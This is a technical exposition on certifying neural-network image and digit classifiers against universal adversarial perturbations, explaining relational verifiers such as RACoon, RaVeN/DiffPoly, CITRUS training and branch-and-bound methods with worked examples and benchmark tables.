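A separate analysis treats η₁ in the first line and η₁ in the second as different symbols with the same name. But d₁ is 6η₁ in both runs, and d₂ is 6η₂, so the verifier can use the same pair of symbols in both lines. It then solves a small linear program to find the smallest t for which some choice of η₁ and η₂ keeps both right-hand sides at or below t. If that minimum is not negative, no universal perturbation exists.

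The optimum is −5.306, at the perturbation (−0.164, 6). This is much better than −13.25 because the two bounds are lowest in opposite corners. The bound on F₁ is −13.25 in one corner, where the bound on F₂ is 5.56, and rises to 18.75 in the other, where the bound on F₂ is −32.44.

We can also check the optimum without a solver. The larger of two numbers is at least as large as any weighted average of them. If we give the first bound a weight of 0.578 and the second a weight of 0.422, the η₁ terms cancel, leaving −4.091 − 1.216η₂. This is lowest at η₂ = 1, where it equals −5.306 up to rounding.

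RACoon, the verifier from Banerjee and Singh's paper on cross-executional refinement, uses the same kind of weighted average for any number of runs. It adjusts the weights and the slopes of every run's ReLU bounds together by gradient descent. Putting all the weight on one run gives that run's separate bound, here −13.25 or −32.44, so the best weights never give a worse result than separate analysis with the same ReLU bounds.

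Banerjee and Singh also prove that, once the linear bounds are fixed, the linear program is exact, meaning that it proves the property whenever those bounds are enough to prove it. So no method could derive a bound higher than −5.306 from the two lines above, and all of the remaining error comes from the lines themselves. At (−0.164, 6), both true margins are 0, but in the first run DeepZ's parallelograms permit outputs of −1.98 for one hidden unit and 0.68 for the other, when both outputs are really 0.

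The shared DeepZ bound of −5.306 is weaker than the −2 that exact separate analysis gives. A relational verifier can give a weaker bound than a good single-run verifier because tracking the shared perturbation doesn't make up for coarse approximations. Neither bound proves the property here, but a tighter ReLU shape can raise the shared bound above −2.

### Encoding the hidden layers

RaVeN can supply such a shape. Its linear program has a variable for every neuron in each run, with constraints that connect each layer to the one before. For an unstable ReLU, it uses DeepPoly's upper line and both lower bounds, y ≥ 0 and y ≥ x, where DeepPoly keeps only one. The three constraints form a triangle, the smallest convex shape that contains the graph.

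This raises the optimum from −5.306 to −1.564. In this network, the whole gain comes from the triangles, since the same layer-by-layer program with DeepZ's parallelograms would return −5.306 again. Banerjee and colleagues instead attribute the gain to the layer-by-layer encoding, which they say preserves more of the dependence between runs. For example, they note that the encoding implies that x₃ is always 6 more in the first run than in the second. The shared noise symbols already imply this, because x₃ is an affine function of the input.

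The next table gives the best lower bound on max(F₁, F₂) for each combination of ReLU shape and link:

| ReLU treatment | Each run alone | Shared perturbation |
|---|---|---|
| DeepZ's parallelogram | −13.25 | −5.306 |
| Triangle | −2 | −1.564 |
| Exact | −2 | 0 |

The triangles give the exact minimum for each run alone, but they are too coarse once the runs share a perturbation, because the joint problem has its worst case at a different input. For F₁ alone, the worst case is in a corner where x₄ is at the upper end of its range and the triangle has no slack. In the joint problem, the optimum moves to (−6, −1.842), where x₄ is in the middle of its range and the triangle is loose. A verifier that is adequate for single runs may therefore need tighter approximations for relational properties.

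At that perturbation the true margins are 0 and 4.32, but the program finds −1.564 for both. It does so by assigning these values:

| Hidden unit | Run | Input | True output | Output in the program |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| x₃ | first | −1.158 | 0 | 0 |
| x₃ | second | −7.158 | 0 | 2.941 |
| x₄ | first | −6.842 | 0 | 0.782 |
| x₄ | second | 2.158 | 2.158 | 2.158 |

Each output satisfies its own triangle, but the unit with input x₃ has a lower input and a higher output in the second run than in the first. This is impossible for a ReLU, whose output never decreases as its input rises. The triangles cannot exclude this combination because each describes one unit in one run.

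### Bounding the differences

RaVeN's last step is difference tracking, which bounds the difference between the two runs at every neuron. At the input, the shared perturbation cancels, so the first coordinate is always 3 higher in the first run than in the second, and the second coordinate is always 3 lower.

An affine layer acts on these differences as it does on the values, except that its constants cancel. For x₃ = x₁ − x₂ the difference is 3 − (−3) = 6, and for x₄ = −2x₁ + x₂ it is −6 − 3 = −9. Neither difference depends on the perturbation.

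If one input to a ReLU is higher than another by some amount, its output is higher by at least 0 and at most that amount, because ReLU has slope 0 or 1 everywhere. So the outputs for x₃ differ by between 0 and 6, and those for x₄ by between −9 and 0. Subtracting DeepZ's separate ranges would show only that the outputs for x₃ differ by between −14.6 and 20.6.

When RaVeN adds these constraints to the program, the optimum becomes 0, which proves that no universal perturbation exists. The solver isn't really needed for this. Writing a prime for values in the second run,

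F₁ + F₂ = 2[ReLU(x₃) − ReLU(x₃′)] + 2[ReLU(x₄′) − ReLU(x₄)].

Both brackets are at least 0, the first because x₃ is 6 more than x₃′ and the second because x₄′ is 9 more than x₄. The sum of the margins is therefore never negative, so the margins cannot both be negative. The bound of 0 is exact, because both margins are 0 at the perturbation (0, 6).

The proof doesn't use the limit of 6 on the perturbation, so the property holds for shared perturbations of any size. It also doesn't use DeepZ's bounds or the triangles. DeepZ could not have proved the property from its own ranges for the margins, which only place F₁ + F₂ between −45.7 and 63.2, while difference tracking places it between 0 and 30.

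This example suits the method unusually well. The network has only one ReLU layer, so the differences entering it are fixed numbers, and the signs of the output weights make both difference bounds support the property. If o₁ were the sum of the two hidden units instead of their difference, the same bounds would place F₁ + F₂ between −18 and 12, which would not determine whether the property holds. In deeper networks, the differences entering later layers are ranges, and the program has to combine them with the bounds on single runs.

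### Splitting into cases

A verifier can also remove the last error without difference tracking, by splitting on the sign of a hidden unit. In 2024, Suresh, Banerjee and Singh, in *Relational Verification Leaps Forward with RABBit*, presented a verifier that combines such splits with a shared perturbation. For the two-run example, one split is enough, on the sign of x₄ in the first run:

- If x₄ is at most 0, its ReLU outputs 0, so F₁ = 2 ReLU(x₃). This is at least 0, and the first run is right.
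- If x₄ is at least 0, then −2d₁ + d₂ is at least 17. With both numbers limited to 6, this forces d₁ to be at most −5.5 and d₂ to be at least 5. In the second run, x₃′ is then negative and x₄′ is at least 9, so F₂ is at least 18, and the second run is right.

In the second case, the sign of x₄ in the first run restricts the perturbation, and this restricts the second run only because both runs share the same perturbation. Without that link, the second run could still start from (17, 8), where its margin is −18, and further splits would not help.

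Suresh and colleagues describe earlier verifiers in terms of the same two losses. The complete verifier α,β-CROWN splits on ReLUs to reduce approximation loss but ignores the dependence between runs. RACoon uses that dependence but does not split, so it still loses precision when it replaces ReLUs with linear bounds. Research on combining splitting with the dependence between runs has continued, for example in *Branch and Bound for Relational Verification of Neural Networks* (2026).

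### When separate analysis is enough

Suppose a single-run verifier finds the exact set of outputs for each run, Y₁ for the first and Y₂ for the second, so there is no approximation loss. If it keeps only these sets, it must allow any output in Y₁ to occur with any output in Y₂. The output region for all the runs together is then the cross product of their separate output regions, a fact Banerjee and colleagues use to prove that the first stage of RaVeN is sound. The cross product contains every combination that linked inputs can produce, but it usually contains others as well, such as margins of −2 and −18 together in the example.

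Exact separate analysis therefore proves a relational property if and only if the output condition holds for every combination of outputs in the cross product. This requirement depends on how the condition relates the runs' outputs.

Separate analysis proves the condition "run 1 is right or run 2 is right" if and only if one of the runs is right on its whole region. If neither is, Y₁ and Y₂ each contain a wrong output, and their cross product contains the pair of wrong outputs, which violates the condition. Separate analysis cannot exclude this pair, even if no linked inputs produce it.

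For the condition **"run 1 is right and run 2 is right"**, exact separate analysis loses nothing, provided that every input in each region has at least one partner that the link allows. If the first run is wrong on some input in its region, that input and its partner violate the condition, so the property is false. The same holds for the second run. So if the property is true, each run is right on its whole region, and an exact single-run verifier will prove it.

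A shared perturbation always meets the proviso, because any perturbation allowed for one input is also allowed for the other. Some other links don't meet it. Suppose two inputs each range from 0 to 1, and the link requires the first to exceed the second by at least 0.5. The first input is then never below 0.5, so mistakes there are harmless, but a separate analysis of the whole region would still count them. Shrinking each region to the inputs that have a partner before analysing the runs avoids this.

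The "and" rule concerns separation loss only, so DeepZ may still fail to prove a true "and" property because of its approximations.

A statement of the form "if the first run predicts class c, then so does the second" is an "or" condition, because it means that either the first run doesn't predict c or the second does. Separate analysis can prove such a statement only if the first run never predicts c or the second always does. Other conditions contain a single inequality that involves outputs from both runs, such as "the output of the first run is at least that of the second". Checking this on the cross product means comparing the lowest output of the first run with the highest output of the second, even if different perturbations produce them.

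The same reasoning extends to k runs and the condition that at least m of them are right. Exact separate analysis proves this if and only if at least m runs are right on their whole regions. Every other run has a wrong output somewhere in its region, and the cross product contains a combination in which all of those runs are wrong at once. With m = 1 this is the "or" rule, and with m = k it is the "and" rule. For a set of images under one shared perturbation, a perfect single-run verifier can therefore guarantee only as many correct answers as there are images that the network classifies correctly under every allowed perturbation.

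## One perturbation added to a set of images

The property in the two-input example was all or nothing: either some perturbation fools the network on both inputs, or none does. For larger sets, ruling out a perturbation that fools the network on every image proves very little. Banerjee and colleagues note that such perturbations "rarely occur in reality", and one that works on four images out of five is already a serious problem. Verifiers therefore bound the worst-case accuracy, which is the share of images that the network still gets right under the most damaging shared perturbation. For k images x₁, …, xₖ it is

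min over d of (1/k) × (number of images xᵢ for which the network classifies xᵢ + d correctly),

where every entry of d lies between −ε and ε. An incomplete verifier gives a lower bound on this number, so higher results are better.

To tailor a perturbation to one image, an attacker has to see the image and compute the perturbation before the image reaches the network. Banerjee and colleagues consider this unrealistic in many settings. They cite attacks that put stickers on a camera or play music near a device listening for its wake word, where one perturbation has to work on whatever input comes next.

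Zeng, Shi and colleagues (2023) point out in *Towards Robustness Certification Against Universal Perturbations* that worst-case accuracy also covers some backdoor attacks. In a backdoor attack, someone alters the training data so that the network gives a chosen wrong answer whenever a fixed pattern, the trigger, appears in the input. If the trigger is faint enough to fit within ε, it is one of the perturbations over which the minimum is taken, so the bound applies even if nobody knows what the trigger looks like.

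### Counting images one at a time

Separate verification can only count the images that the network classifies correctly under every perturbation of size ε. Their share is a sound lower bound on the worst-case accuracy, but it can be far too low. Suppose the network can be fooled on each of five images, but no single perturbation fools it on more than one. An exact single-run verifier then certifies 0%, while the worst-case accuracy is 80%. The gap arises because separate verification takes the worst perturbation for each image before averaging, whereas worst-case accuracy is the lowest average that one shared perturbation can produce.

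Banerjee and colleagues attribute this baseline to Khedr and Shoukry's *CertiFair* (2022), which introduced product networks for a different property, individual fairness. That property compares the network's outputs for a pair of inputs, such as two similar loan applicants. *CertiFair* passes the pair through a product network, checks the result with an existing verifier, and describes the method as sound and complete for fairness. A method that ignored the similarity between the two applicants could not be complete, so the criticism that it treats runs as independent probably fits the image baseline better than the original method.

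### Linking the runs at the input

Zeng and colleagues were the first to certify worst-case accuracy with a shared perturbation. Their method is the I/O formulation from the two-input example, with one linear lower bound for each image i and each wrong class j, on the margin by which the correct class beats class j:

margin ≥ aᵢⱼ · d + bᵢⱼ.

The coefficients come from auto_LiRPA, which computes linear bounds much as CROWN does. DeepZ can also produce bounds of this form. All images share the same d.

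Suppose the same perturbation d, between −1 and 1, is added to one pixel in each of two images, and the margins are at least 0.5 + d for the first image and 0.5 − d for the second. Each bound can fall to −0.5, so separate verification certifies neither image. But the first bound is positive unless d is at most −0.5, and the second is positive unless d is at least 0.5. No d meets both conditions, so analysing the images together shows that the worst-case accuracy is at least 50%.

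A linear program could decide whether two inputs fail together. Counting failures requires binary variables, so Zeng and colleagues use a mixed-integer program. Each image has one binary variable that is 1 if the network is certifiably right on it, and one for each wrong class to pick out the class with the lowest margin bound. The program minimises the average of the first variable across images, over all allowed d. With ten classes, each image needs ten binary variables, regardless of the network's size.

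They tested the method on 100 random images at a time, repeated three times. These are some of the certified accuracies:

| Dataset, network and training | ε | Separate | Shared perturbation |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, Conv-4-layer, standard | 6/255 | 69.0% | 78.7% |
| MNIST, Conv-4-layer, standard | 8/255 | 40.7% | 52.0% |
| MNIST, Conv-4-layer, adversarial | 32/255 | 54.3% | 67.0% |
| MNIST, Conv-big, standard | 4/255 | 41.7% | 45.3% |
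| MNIST, Conv-big, standard | 8/255 | 0% | 0% |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-2B, adversarial | 3/255 | 28.7% | 33.0% |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-4B, adversarial | 3/255 | 0% | 0% |

The largest gain in their tests was 12.7 points. Where separate verification certified nothing, sharing the perturbation didn't help either. The linear bounds in those cases were probably so loose that they were negative even near d = 0, so it made no difference which d the images shared.

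### From a sample to all images

A universal perturbation is meant to work on images the attacker has never seen, so a bound for 100 particular images is only a step towards the answer. Zeng and colleagues prove that, with probability at least 1 − ξ over the random choice of n images, the accuracy on the whole data distribution under any allowed perturbation is at least the certified accuracy on the sample minus t, where t solves

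(1 + 4t) ln(1 + 4t) − 4t = (4/n) ln(1/ξ).

The proof needs a guarantee for only one perturbation, even though the program searches over infinitely many. That perturbation is d*, the worst one for the whole distribution. Because d* doesn't depend on the sample, the certified share of the sample under d* is unlikely to exceed the certified share of the distribution under d* by more than t. The program's minimum can't be higher than its value at d*, so finding a perturbation that is unusually bad for the sample only makes the final bound more cautious.

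At 90% confidence, t is about 3.5 percentage points for 1,000 images and 11.5 points for 100. For five images it is 62 points, which leaves almost no guarantee. For the Conv-4-layer network with standard training, at ε = 6/255, Zeng and colleagues showed from 1,000 images, with at least 90% confidence, that accuracy on the distribution is above 84.73%.

Adding back the 3.5 points gives a certified accuracy of about 88% on those 1,000 images, compared with 78.7% in the tests on 100. Larger sets tend to give higher figures because the same perturbation has to work against more images. If we split 1,000 images into ten batches and average the batches' worst-case accuracies, the attacker can use a different perturbation for each batch instead of one for all 1,000 images. Separate verification treats each image as its own batch, so the attacker can use a different perturbation for every image.

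### Bounding differences with DiffPoly

Zeng and colleagues' linear bounds describe each run alone, and only d links the runs. RaVeN also tracks the differences between runs. This took a few lines of arithmetic in the two-input example, but for deep networks RaVeN uses an abstract domain called DiffPoly. DiffPoly combines DeepPoly's linear expressions with the Zone domain from program analysis, which bounds differences between pairs of variables.

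DiffPoly analyses one pair of runs at a time. For each neuron, it stores a range and linear lower and upper bounds for the value in the first run, the value in the second run, and the first value minus the second. DeepZ or another single-run verifier supplies the ranges for each run, so any improvement in those ranges also benefits RaVeN.

Affine layers work as they did in the two-input example. At a ReLU, write Δ for the difference between the two inputs and D for the difference between the two outputs. If Δ can't change sign, D lies between 0 and Δ, as before. The two-input example never needed the remaining case, in which Δ ranges from a negative number L to a positive number U. DiffPoly then uses

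−L(Δ − U)/(U − L) ≤ D ≤ U(Δ − L)/(U − L).

The upper line runs from 0 at Δ = L to U at Δ = U, and the lower line runs from L to 0 over the same range. For L = −2 and U = 6, the rule gives 0.25Δ − 1.5 ≤ D ≤ 0.75Δ + 1.5. At Δ = 0 it allows any D between −1.5 and 1.5, although two equal inputs always give equal outputs. So difference tracking introduces its own approximation loss when a verifier can't determine which run has the larger value.

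A second set of rules uses the bounds DeepZ computed for each run. If the ReLU is always on in both runs, D equals Δ. If it is always off in both, D is 0. If it is always on in the first run and always off in the second, D equals the first run's input, which can be much smaller than Δ. For example, if the first input lies between 1 and 4 and the second between −5 and −1, Δ can be as large as 9, but D is at most 4. When the ReLU is unstable in at least one run, DiffPoly combines the single-run linear bounds instead.

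Often several rules apply. DiffPoly keeps only one lower and one upper expression for each difference, the ones with the tightest numerical bounds, because carrying all of them through the network would take too much computation, but the final program includes every valid bound.

Sigmoid and tanh units follow the same pattern, with the function's smallest and largest slopes in place of 0 and 1. For a sigmoid whose inputs stay between −2 and 2, the slope lies between about 0.105 and 0.25, so an input difference of 1 produces an output difference between those two values.

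DiffPoly turns the linear expressions into numeric bounds by back-substitution, as DeepPoly does, and keeps the tightest bound it finds on the way to the input. Under a shared perturbation, the differences at the input are the pixel differences between the two original images, whatever ε is. The rules based on the sign of Δ use only differences, so the bounds they give on their own don't depend on ε, but DeepZ's ranges widen as ε grows. This probably explains why Banerjee and colleagues found that RaVeN's relative advantage increased with ε.

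### From pairs of runs to a count

RaVeN runs DiffPoly on every pair of images, or 10 analyses for five images and 4,950 for a hundred. In the worst case, the time for each analysis grows with the cube of the number of neurons. RaVeN then builds one mixed-integer program from the shared perturbation, the linear constraints for each layer in each run, and the difference bounds for each pair. Like Zeng and colleagues' program, this program minimises the number of images that the network classifies correctly.

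Integer variables appear only in this last step. For each image, one variable per class records whether the correct class scores at least as high as that class, and one more records whether the image counts as correct. Five images with ten classes therefore need 55 integer variables. This number doesn't grow with the size of the network, because linear constraints represent all the ReLUs.

### The image tests

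Banerjee and colleagues tested RaVeN on batches of five randomly chosen images, repeated each test 20 times and averaged the certified accuracies. They used four convolutional networks for MNIST and four for CIFAR-10. Half were trained with DiffAI and half with CROWN-IBP, both of which use a verifier's bounds during training. The two baselines were separate verification and the method of Zeng and colleagues, which links runs only at the input. Unless stated otherwise, DeepZ supplied the single-run bounds for RaVeN and both baselines.

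RaVeN certified more than either baseline on all eight networks. Its lead reached 25 percentage points, or 1.25 images in a batch of five, on the MNIST network IBP-Small at ε = 0.1 and on the CIFAR-10 network of the same name. RaVeN also did better than the baselines on the four MNIST networks when DeepPoly replaced DeepZ.

In a variant of the test, the attacker tries to make the network assign every image to one chosen class. On a CIFAR-10 network with standard training, RaVeN certified 70% for one target class at ε = 4/255, while both baselines certified 33%.

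The input-only link hardly improved on separate verification in RaVeN's CIFAR-10 tests, although Zeng and colleagues had gained up to 12.7 points with it. Batch size is probably part of the reason, because an attacker who can choose a new perturbation for every five images is much less constrained than one who must use the same perturbation on a hundred. The two papers also used different networks and different sources of linear bounds, so RaVeN's small gain doesn't show that the input link is useless on larger sets.

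RaVeN's results are also conservative, for the same reason. Any single perturbation that can be applied to all 100 images can also be applied to each batch of five, so the average of the 20 batch results is a valid lower bound on the worst-case accuracy for all 100. Analysing the 100 images jointly might give a higher bound, but it would require hundreds of times as many pair analyses as one batch.

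On IBP-Small for CIFAR-10 at ε = 8/255, RaVeN certified 15% without difference bounds and 37% with them. Both versions used the shared perturbation and the triangle constraints for ReLUs, so the increase came from the difference bounds.

The extra precision takes time. These are average times in seconds for a batch of five images:

| Dataset and network | Parameters | Separate | Input link | RaVeN | Solver's part of RaVeN |
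|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, IBP-Small | 60,000 | 0.04 | 0.12 | 1.98 | 1.01 |
| MNIST, ConvSmall | 80,000 | 0.30 | 0.39 | 7.40 | 4.06 |
| MNIST, IBP | 400,000 | 0.42 | 0.46 | 19.33 | 7.79 |
| MNIST, ConvBig | 1.8 million | 6.46 | 6.50 | 23.19 | 16.61 |
| CIFAR-10, IBP-Small | 60,000 | 0.29 | 0.47 | 8.39 | 5.03 |
| CIFAR-10, ConvSmall | 80,000 | 0.44 | 0.57 | 12.59 | 6.61 |
| CIFAR-10, IBP | 2.2 million | 36.44 | 36.56 | 200.16 | 161.66 |
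| CIFAR-10, ConvBig | 2.5 million | 16.19 | 16.29 | 185.05 | 161.63 |

The input link adds at most 0.2 seconds. RaVeN takes 3.6 to 50 times as long as separate verification, and on the two largest networks the mixed-integer solver accounts for most of that time. Banerjee and colleagues point out that extra time wouldn't improve the baselines' results, because the baselines have already computed all they can. On IBP-Small for CIFAR-10, leaving out the difference bounds cuts RaVeN's time from 8.39 to 3.94 seconds, mostly because DiffPoly doesn't run.

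### How much of the gap is imprecision

A lead of 25 points over DeepZ combines separation loss with approximation loss. Separation loss arises because DeepZ verifies each image against perturbations made specially for it, rather than against one perturbation added to all the images. Some of the images it fails to certify may really be vulnerable to such an individual perturbation, in which case DeepZ is right not to certify them. Only the approximation loss is due to DeepZ's imprecision.

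Attacks on single images would help to divide it, because no sound single-run verifier, however precise, can certify an image on which an attack succeeds. Banerjee and colleagues don't report such attacks, but they do compare RaVeN with complete single-run verifiers, whose results approach from below the most that single-run analysis can certify.

The 15% and 37% figures are both lower bounds on the same quantity for the same network. The true value is therefore at least 37%, and the version without difference bounds, which gave 15%, was at least 22 points too low. That version already included the shared perturbation, so none of the shortfall comes from dropping the link between inputs. The paper gives no results for actual universal attacks, which would provide an upper bound, so it is unknown how far above 37% the true value is.

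Zeng and colleagues do give such results. They ran three universal attacks against networks with different kinds of training. The table sets the certified accuracy beside the lowest accuracy that any of the three attacks achieved:

| Training | Certified, ε = 16/255 | Attacked, ε = 16/255 | Certified, ε = 80/255 | Attacked, ε = 80/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 0.3% | 98.6% | 0% | 26.5% |
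| Single-image attacks (FGSM) | 27.3% | 98.9% | 0% | 79.2% |
| Single-image attacks (PGD) | 30.7% | 98.8% | 0% | 95.1% |
| Universal attacks (FGSM) | 24.0% | 98.8% | 0% | 96.7% |
| Universal attacks (PGD) | 29.0% | 98.9% | 0% | 97.5% |
| Interval bounds (IBP) | 95.7% | 98.6% | 40.7% | 94.8% |

(FGSM is a one-step attack and PGD repeats smaller steps. The paper labels these results CIFAR-10, but accuracies near 99% look much more like MNIST. The attacked accuracies also seem to come from a larger set of images than the certified ones, so small differences between the columns mean little.)

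The true worst-case accuracy lies between the certified accuracy and the accuracy under attack. For the network trained on PGD attacks, these are 68 points apart at ε = 16/255, far more than the gain from sharing the perturbation in any of Zeng and colleagues' tests. Stronger attacks might lower the accuracy under attack, and tighter bounds would raise the certified accuracy. On the IBP network, the gap is only about three points, because IBP trains the network to have tight bounds, but it grows to 54 points at the larger ε.

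Certified accuracy is thus a poor way to compare defences when the bounds are loose. Zeng and colleagues write that training on universal attacks can give higher certified accuracy at the larger ε than training on single-image attacks, but they report 0% for both, and only the accuracy under attack is higher with universal training.

Backdoors provide another check, because the experimenter knows a perturbation that works. Zeng and colleagues planted a faint trigger of size 5/255 in an MNIST network. Its certified accuracy fell sharply before ε reached 5/255, as it must if the bound is sound and the trigger works. The same architecture trained on clean data showed no comparable drop. When the trigger was conspicuous and changed pixels by the full brightness range, the poisoned and clean networks had similar certified accuracy, because the bounds had become useless long before ε was that large.

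### Training against universal perturbations

The first training methods for this threat used simulated attacks. Mummadi, Brox and Metzen (2018), in *Defending Against Universal Perturbations With Shared Adversarial Training*, found that adversarial training, in which a network learns from attacked images, works better against universal perturbations than against perturbations tailored to single images. The universal perturbations that still fooled the trained networks were clearly visible. However, adversarial training doesn't guarantee robustness. Ordinary certified training aims to provide a guarantee, but it prepares the network for attacks on single images and so tends to reduce accuracy on clean images.

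*Cross-Input Certified Training for Universal Perturbations* (Xu and Singh, 2024) introduced CITRUS, the first certified training method for universal perturbations. Ordinary certified training minimises the average of each image's worst-case loss. Xu and Singh want to minimise the highest average loss that one perturbation shared by all the images can cause. This loss is lower but much harder to compute, so they look for an upper bound on it that is tighter than the average of the separate worst-case losses.

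Suppose the worst shared perturbation fools the network on κ images. For any k up to κ, it belongs to the set of perturbations that fool the network on at least k images. If each image is given its own worst perturbation from that set, the average loss is at least as high as the loss under the worst shared perturbation, so it is an upper bound. Increasing k shrinks the set and tightens the bound. With k = 1, the method is much like ordinary certified training. The best choice is k = κ, but finding κ is as hard as the original problem, so CITRUS uses k = 2. The bound can fail if no perturbation fools the network on two images, but such a network hardly needs further training against universal attacks.

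Even finding the perturbations that fool two images would take too much computation. A perturbation that fools two images in a batch must fool at least one image other than the one currently in training, so for each image CITRUS need only consider perturbations that fool the others. For every other image in the batch, CITRUS runs an attack to find a damaging perturbation, adds that perturbation to the current image, and draws a small box around the result. It passes each box through the network with interval arithmetic and adds up the losses. It never uses the perturbation tailored to the current image, and Xu and Singh say that this omission reduces the over-regularisation that lowers the accuracy of other certified methods.

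The boxes are much smaller than the full region, so the training loss is not a sound upper bound. A verifier has to provide the guarantee after training.

In tests on datasets including CIFAR-10 and TinyImageNet, CITRUS improved accuracy on clean images by up to 10.3% over earlier certified training methods and achieved the best certified accuracy under universal perturbations. Its certified accuracy was 35.62%, compared with 1.51% for the older approach of training on simulated universal attacks. That contrast probably overstates the difference in actual robustness. In Zeng and colleagues' tests, networks trained on simulated attacks also had low certified accuracy, but they lost almost no accuracy under any of the universal attacks tried at ε = 16/255.

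## Strings of digits, and whether a stronger single-run verifier closes the gap

DeepZ dates from 2018, and more precise single-run verifiers have appeared since. RaVeN's lead over DeepZ might come from DeepZ's coarse approximations, in which case a more precise single-run verifier could match RaVeN without linking any runs. The two-input example showed that even exact single-run analysis can miss a true relational property, but one tiny network can't show how often this matters in practice. Researchers have since compared relational verifiers with complete single-run verifiers, which have no approximation loss given enough time.

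### Reading a string of digits

In one of these comparisons, a network reads a string of 20 images, each showing a handwritten 0 or 1. A faulty camera or scanner adds the same distortion d to every image. The Hamming distance between two strings of equal length is the number of positions at which they differ. The verifier has to bound the largest possible distance between the true string and the string the network reads, which is

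max over d of the number of images xᵢ for which the network misreads xᵢ + d,

where every entry of d lies between −ε and ε. An incomplete verifier gives an upper bound, so lower results are better. This is worst-case accuracy in different units. For example, a bound of 10 errors in 20 certifies an accuracy of 50%.

With only two classes, one shared distortion can do much less harm than 20 separate ones. Suppose a linear classifier scores each image and reads a 1 if the score is positive and a 0 if it is negative. The string has ten 1s, each scoring 1, and ten 0s, each scoring −1, and a distortion can shift a score by up to 2 in either direction. For every digit, some distortion causes a misreading, so separate analysis allows 20 errors. But a shared distortion shifts all the scores by the same amount. An upward shift can only cause errors on the 0s and a downward shift only on the 1s, so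 a shared distortion causes at most ten errors. This classifier has no ReLUs, so there is no approximation loss. DeepZ and the best complete verifier would both give 20, and the ten extra errors are all separation loss.

Banerjee and colleagues tested a fully connected network with 200 hidden neurons, trained on simulated attacks to tell 0s from 1s. For this property, they computed the single-run bounds with DeepPoly rather than DeepZ. With tanh units and ε = 0.3, separate verification could not rule out errors on all 20 digits. Linking the runs at the input reduced the average bound on errors only to 19.85, while RaVeN reduced it to 15.

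### Branch and bound

Complete verifiers remove approximation loss by branch and bound. The verifier first runs a fast incomplete analysis on the whole region. If the bound is too weak, it picks an unstable ReLU and splits the problem into two subproblems, one where the unit's input is at most 0 and one where it is at least 0. The ReLU is linear in each subproblem, so it no longer needs an approximation. The verifier then bounds both subproblems and splits again wherever the bound is still too weak. It stops when it has proved every subproblem or found a real counterexample.

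DeepZ gives an upper bound of 2.5 instead of 2 for the small network from the first section. A single split on the sign of x₁ − x₂ removes the whole error. The output is then 2x₁ in one case and x₁ + x₂ in the other, and neither can exceed 2 when both inputs are between 0 and 1.

*Mining Verdict Boundaries for Neural Network Verification* (2026) calls branch and bound the backbone of several advanced tools and notes that the method works with any incomplete verifier. One of these tools is α,β-CROWN, named after two sets of numbers that it tunes by gradient ascent. Each α is the slope of a line y = αx that bounds an unstable ReLU from below when the verifier hasn't split that ReLU, and any α between 0 and 1 is sound. DeepPoly sets the slope to 0 or 1, whichever gives the triangle with the smaller area, whereas α,β-CROWN searches for the slopes that give the best bound at the output.

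The β's account for the conditions that splits add. Suppose the margin is at least x, where x ranges from −1 to 1, and a split has added the condition x ≥ 0. If the verifier ignores the condition, it gets a bound of −1. It can instead subtract βx from x, for some β ≥ 0. This never raises the expression where the condition holds, so the minimum of x − βx over the whole interval is a sound lower bound. That minimum is −|1 − β|. With β = 1 it is 0, which is the exact minimum of x under the condition. Gradient ascent does not have to find the best β, because every β ≥ 0 gives a sound bound.

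The choice of which unit to split strongly affects running time. A common heuristic, BaBSR, estimates how much each split would improve the final bound and picks the one with the largest estimate. MNBaB, another complete verifier, combines branch and bound with constraints that cover several neurons at once. These methods are still in use. *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (2026), for example, uses α,β-CROWN for complete verification of single runs.

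### RaVeN against complete single-run verifiers

Banerjee and colleagues ran MNBaB and α,β-CROWN on each image separately and counted every image they failed to prove as a possible error. They compared the totals with RaVeN's results on the digit strings and on the CIFAR-10 network IBP-Small:

| Test | RaVeN | MNBaB | α,β-CROWN |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 digits, ReLU, ε = 0.25: most errors possible | 10 | 18 | 18.5 |
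| Average time per string | 4.92 s | 209.38 s | 185.91 s |
| IBP-Small, ε = 8/255: certified accuracy | 37% | 25% | 16% |
| Average time per batch of five | 8.39 s | 23.13 s | 39.92 s |

RaVeN's bound of 10 is what we would expect, based on the linear classifier, for a string with equal numbers of 0s and 1s. The trained network isn't linear, but a distortion that makes it misread 0s as 1s probably makes it misread few 1s as 0s.

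The gaps in the table reflect both timeouts and the loss from analysing runs separately. A complete verifier can fail to prove an image because it finds a real attack or because it runs out of time, and Banerjee and colleagues allowed two minutes per image. Two complete verifiers must agree on every image that both finish. On IBP-Small their results differ by nine percentage points, so α,β-CROWN must have left at least 9% of the images undecided.

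On the digit strings they differ by only half an error. MNBaB's average time per string is less than two full timeouts. If that average is typical of ε = 0.25, MNBaB found real attacks on most of the 18 digits it could not verify. More time would not help with those digits, so most of RaVeN's lead would be separation loss. But the average may include easier values of ε, so this is only suggestive.

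On IBP-Small, RaVeN without difference bounds certified 15%. MNBaB, which analyses each run separately, certified more. Using the shared perturbation therefore helped less than analysing each run precisely, until RaVeN also bounded the differences at the hidden layers.

α,β-CROWN gave a better bound than RaVeN on the digit strings when the network used sigmoid units and ε was small. The version tested didn't branch on sigmoid units, so its advantage came from tuning the linear bounds. At small ε, few digits are likely to have attacks of their own, which leaves little separation loss for RaVeN to remove. RaVeN can also take its single-run bounds from α,β-CROWN or MNBaB, but Banerjee and colleagues chose DeepZ and DeepPoly for their speed.

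### Tuning the slopes of all runs together

RACoon, the verifier of Banerjee and Singh, brings the slope tuning of α,β-CROWN to linked runs. For each run i, it has a linear lower bound on the margin,

marginᵢ ≥ aᵢ + Lᵢ · d,

where aᵢ is the bound at the unperturbed image and Lᵢ lists one coefficient for each entry of the perturbation. Both depend on the slopes chosen for the ReLUs in that run.

As in the two-input example, a weighted average of these bounds is a lower bound on the largest margin. Each run has a weight λᵢ of at least 0, and the weights add up to 1. The average is Σᵢ λᵢaᵢ + (Σᵢ λᵢLᵢ) · d. To minimise it, each entry of d moves to −ε or ε, whichever lowers the total. The result is

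G = Σᵢ λᵢaᵢ − ε Σⱼ |Σᵢ λᵢLᵢ[j]|,

where j runs over the entries of d. If G is at least 0 for some choice of weights and slopes, no shared perturbation fools the network on all these runs. This is called a dual bound because the weights are the multipliers in the Lagrangian dual of the linear program that shares d. The formula contains no inner minimisation, so gradient ascent can improve the weights and slopes together. It may miss the best values, but the bound is sound wherever it stops.

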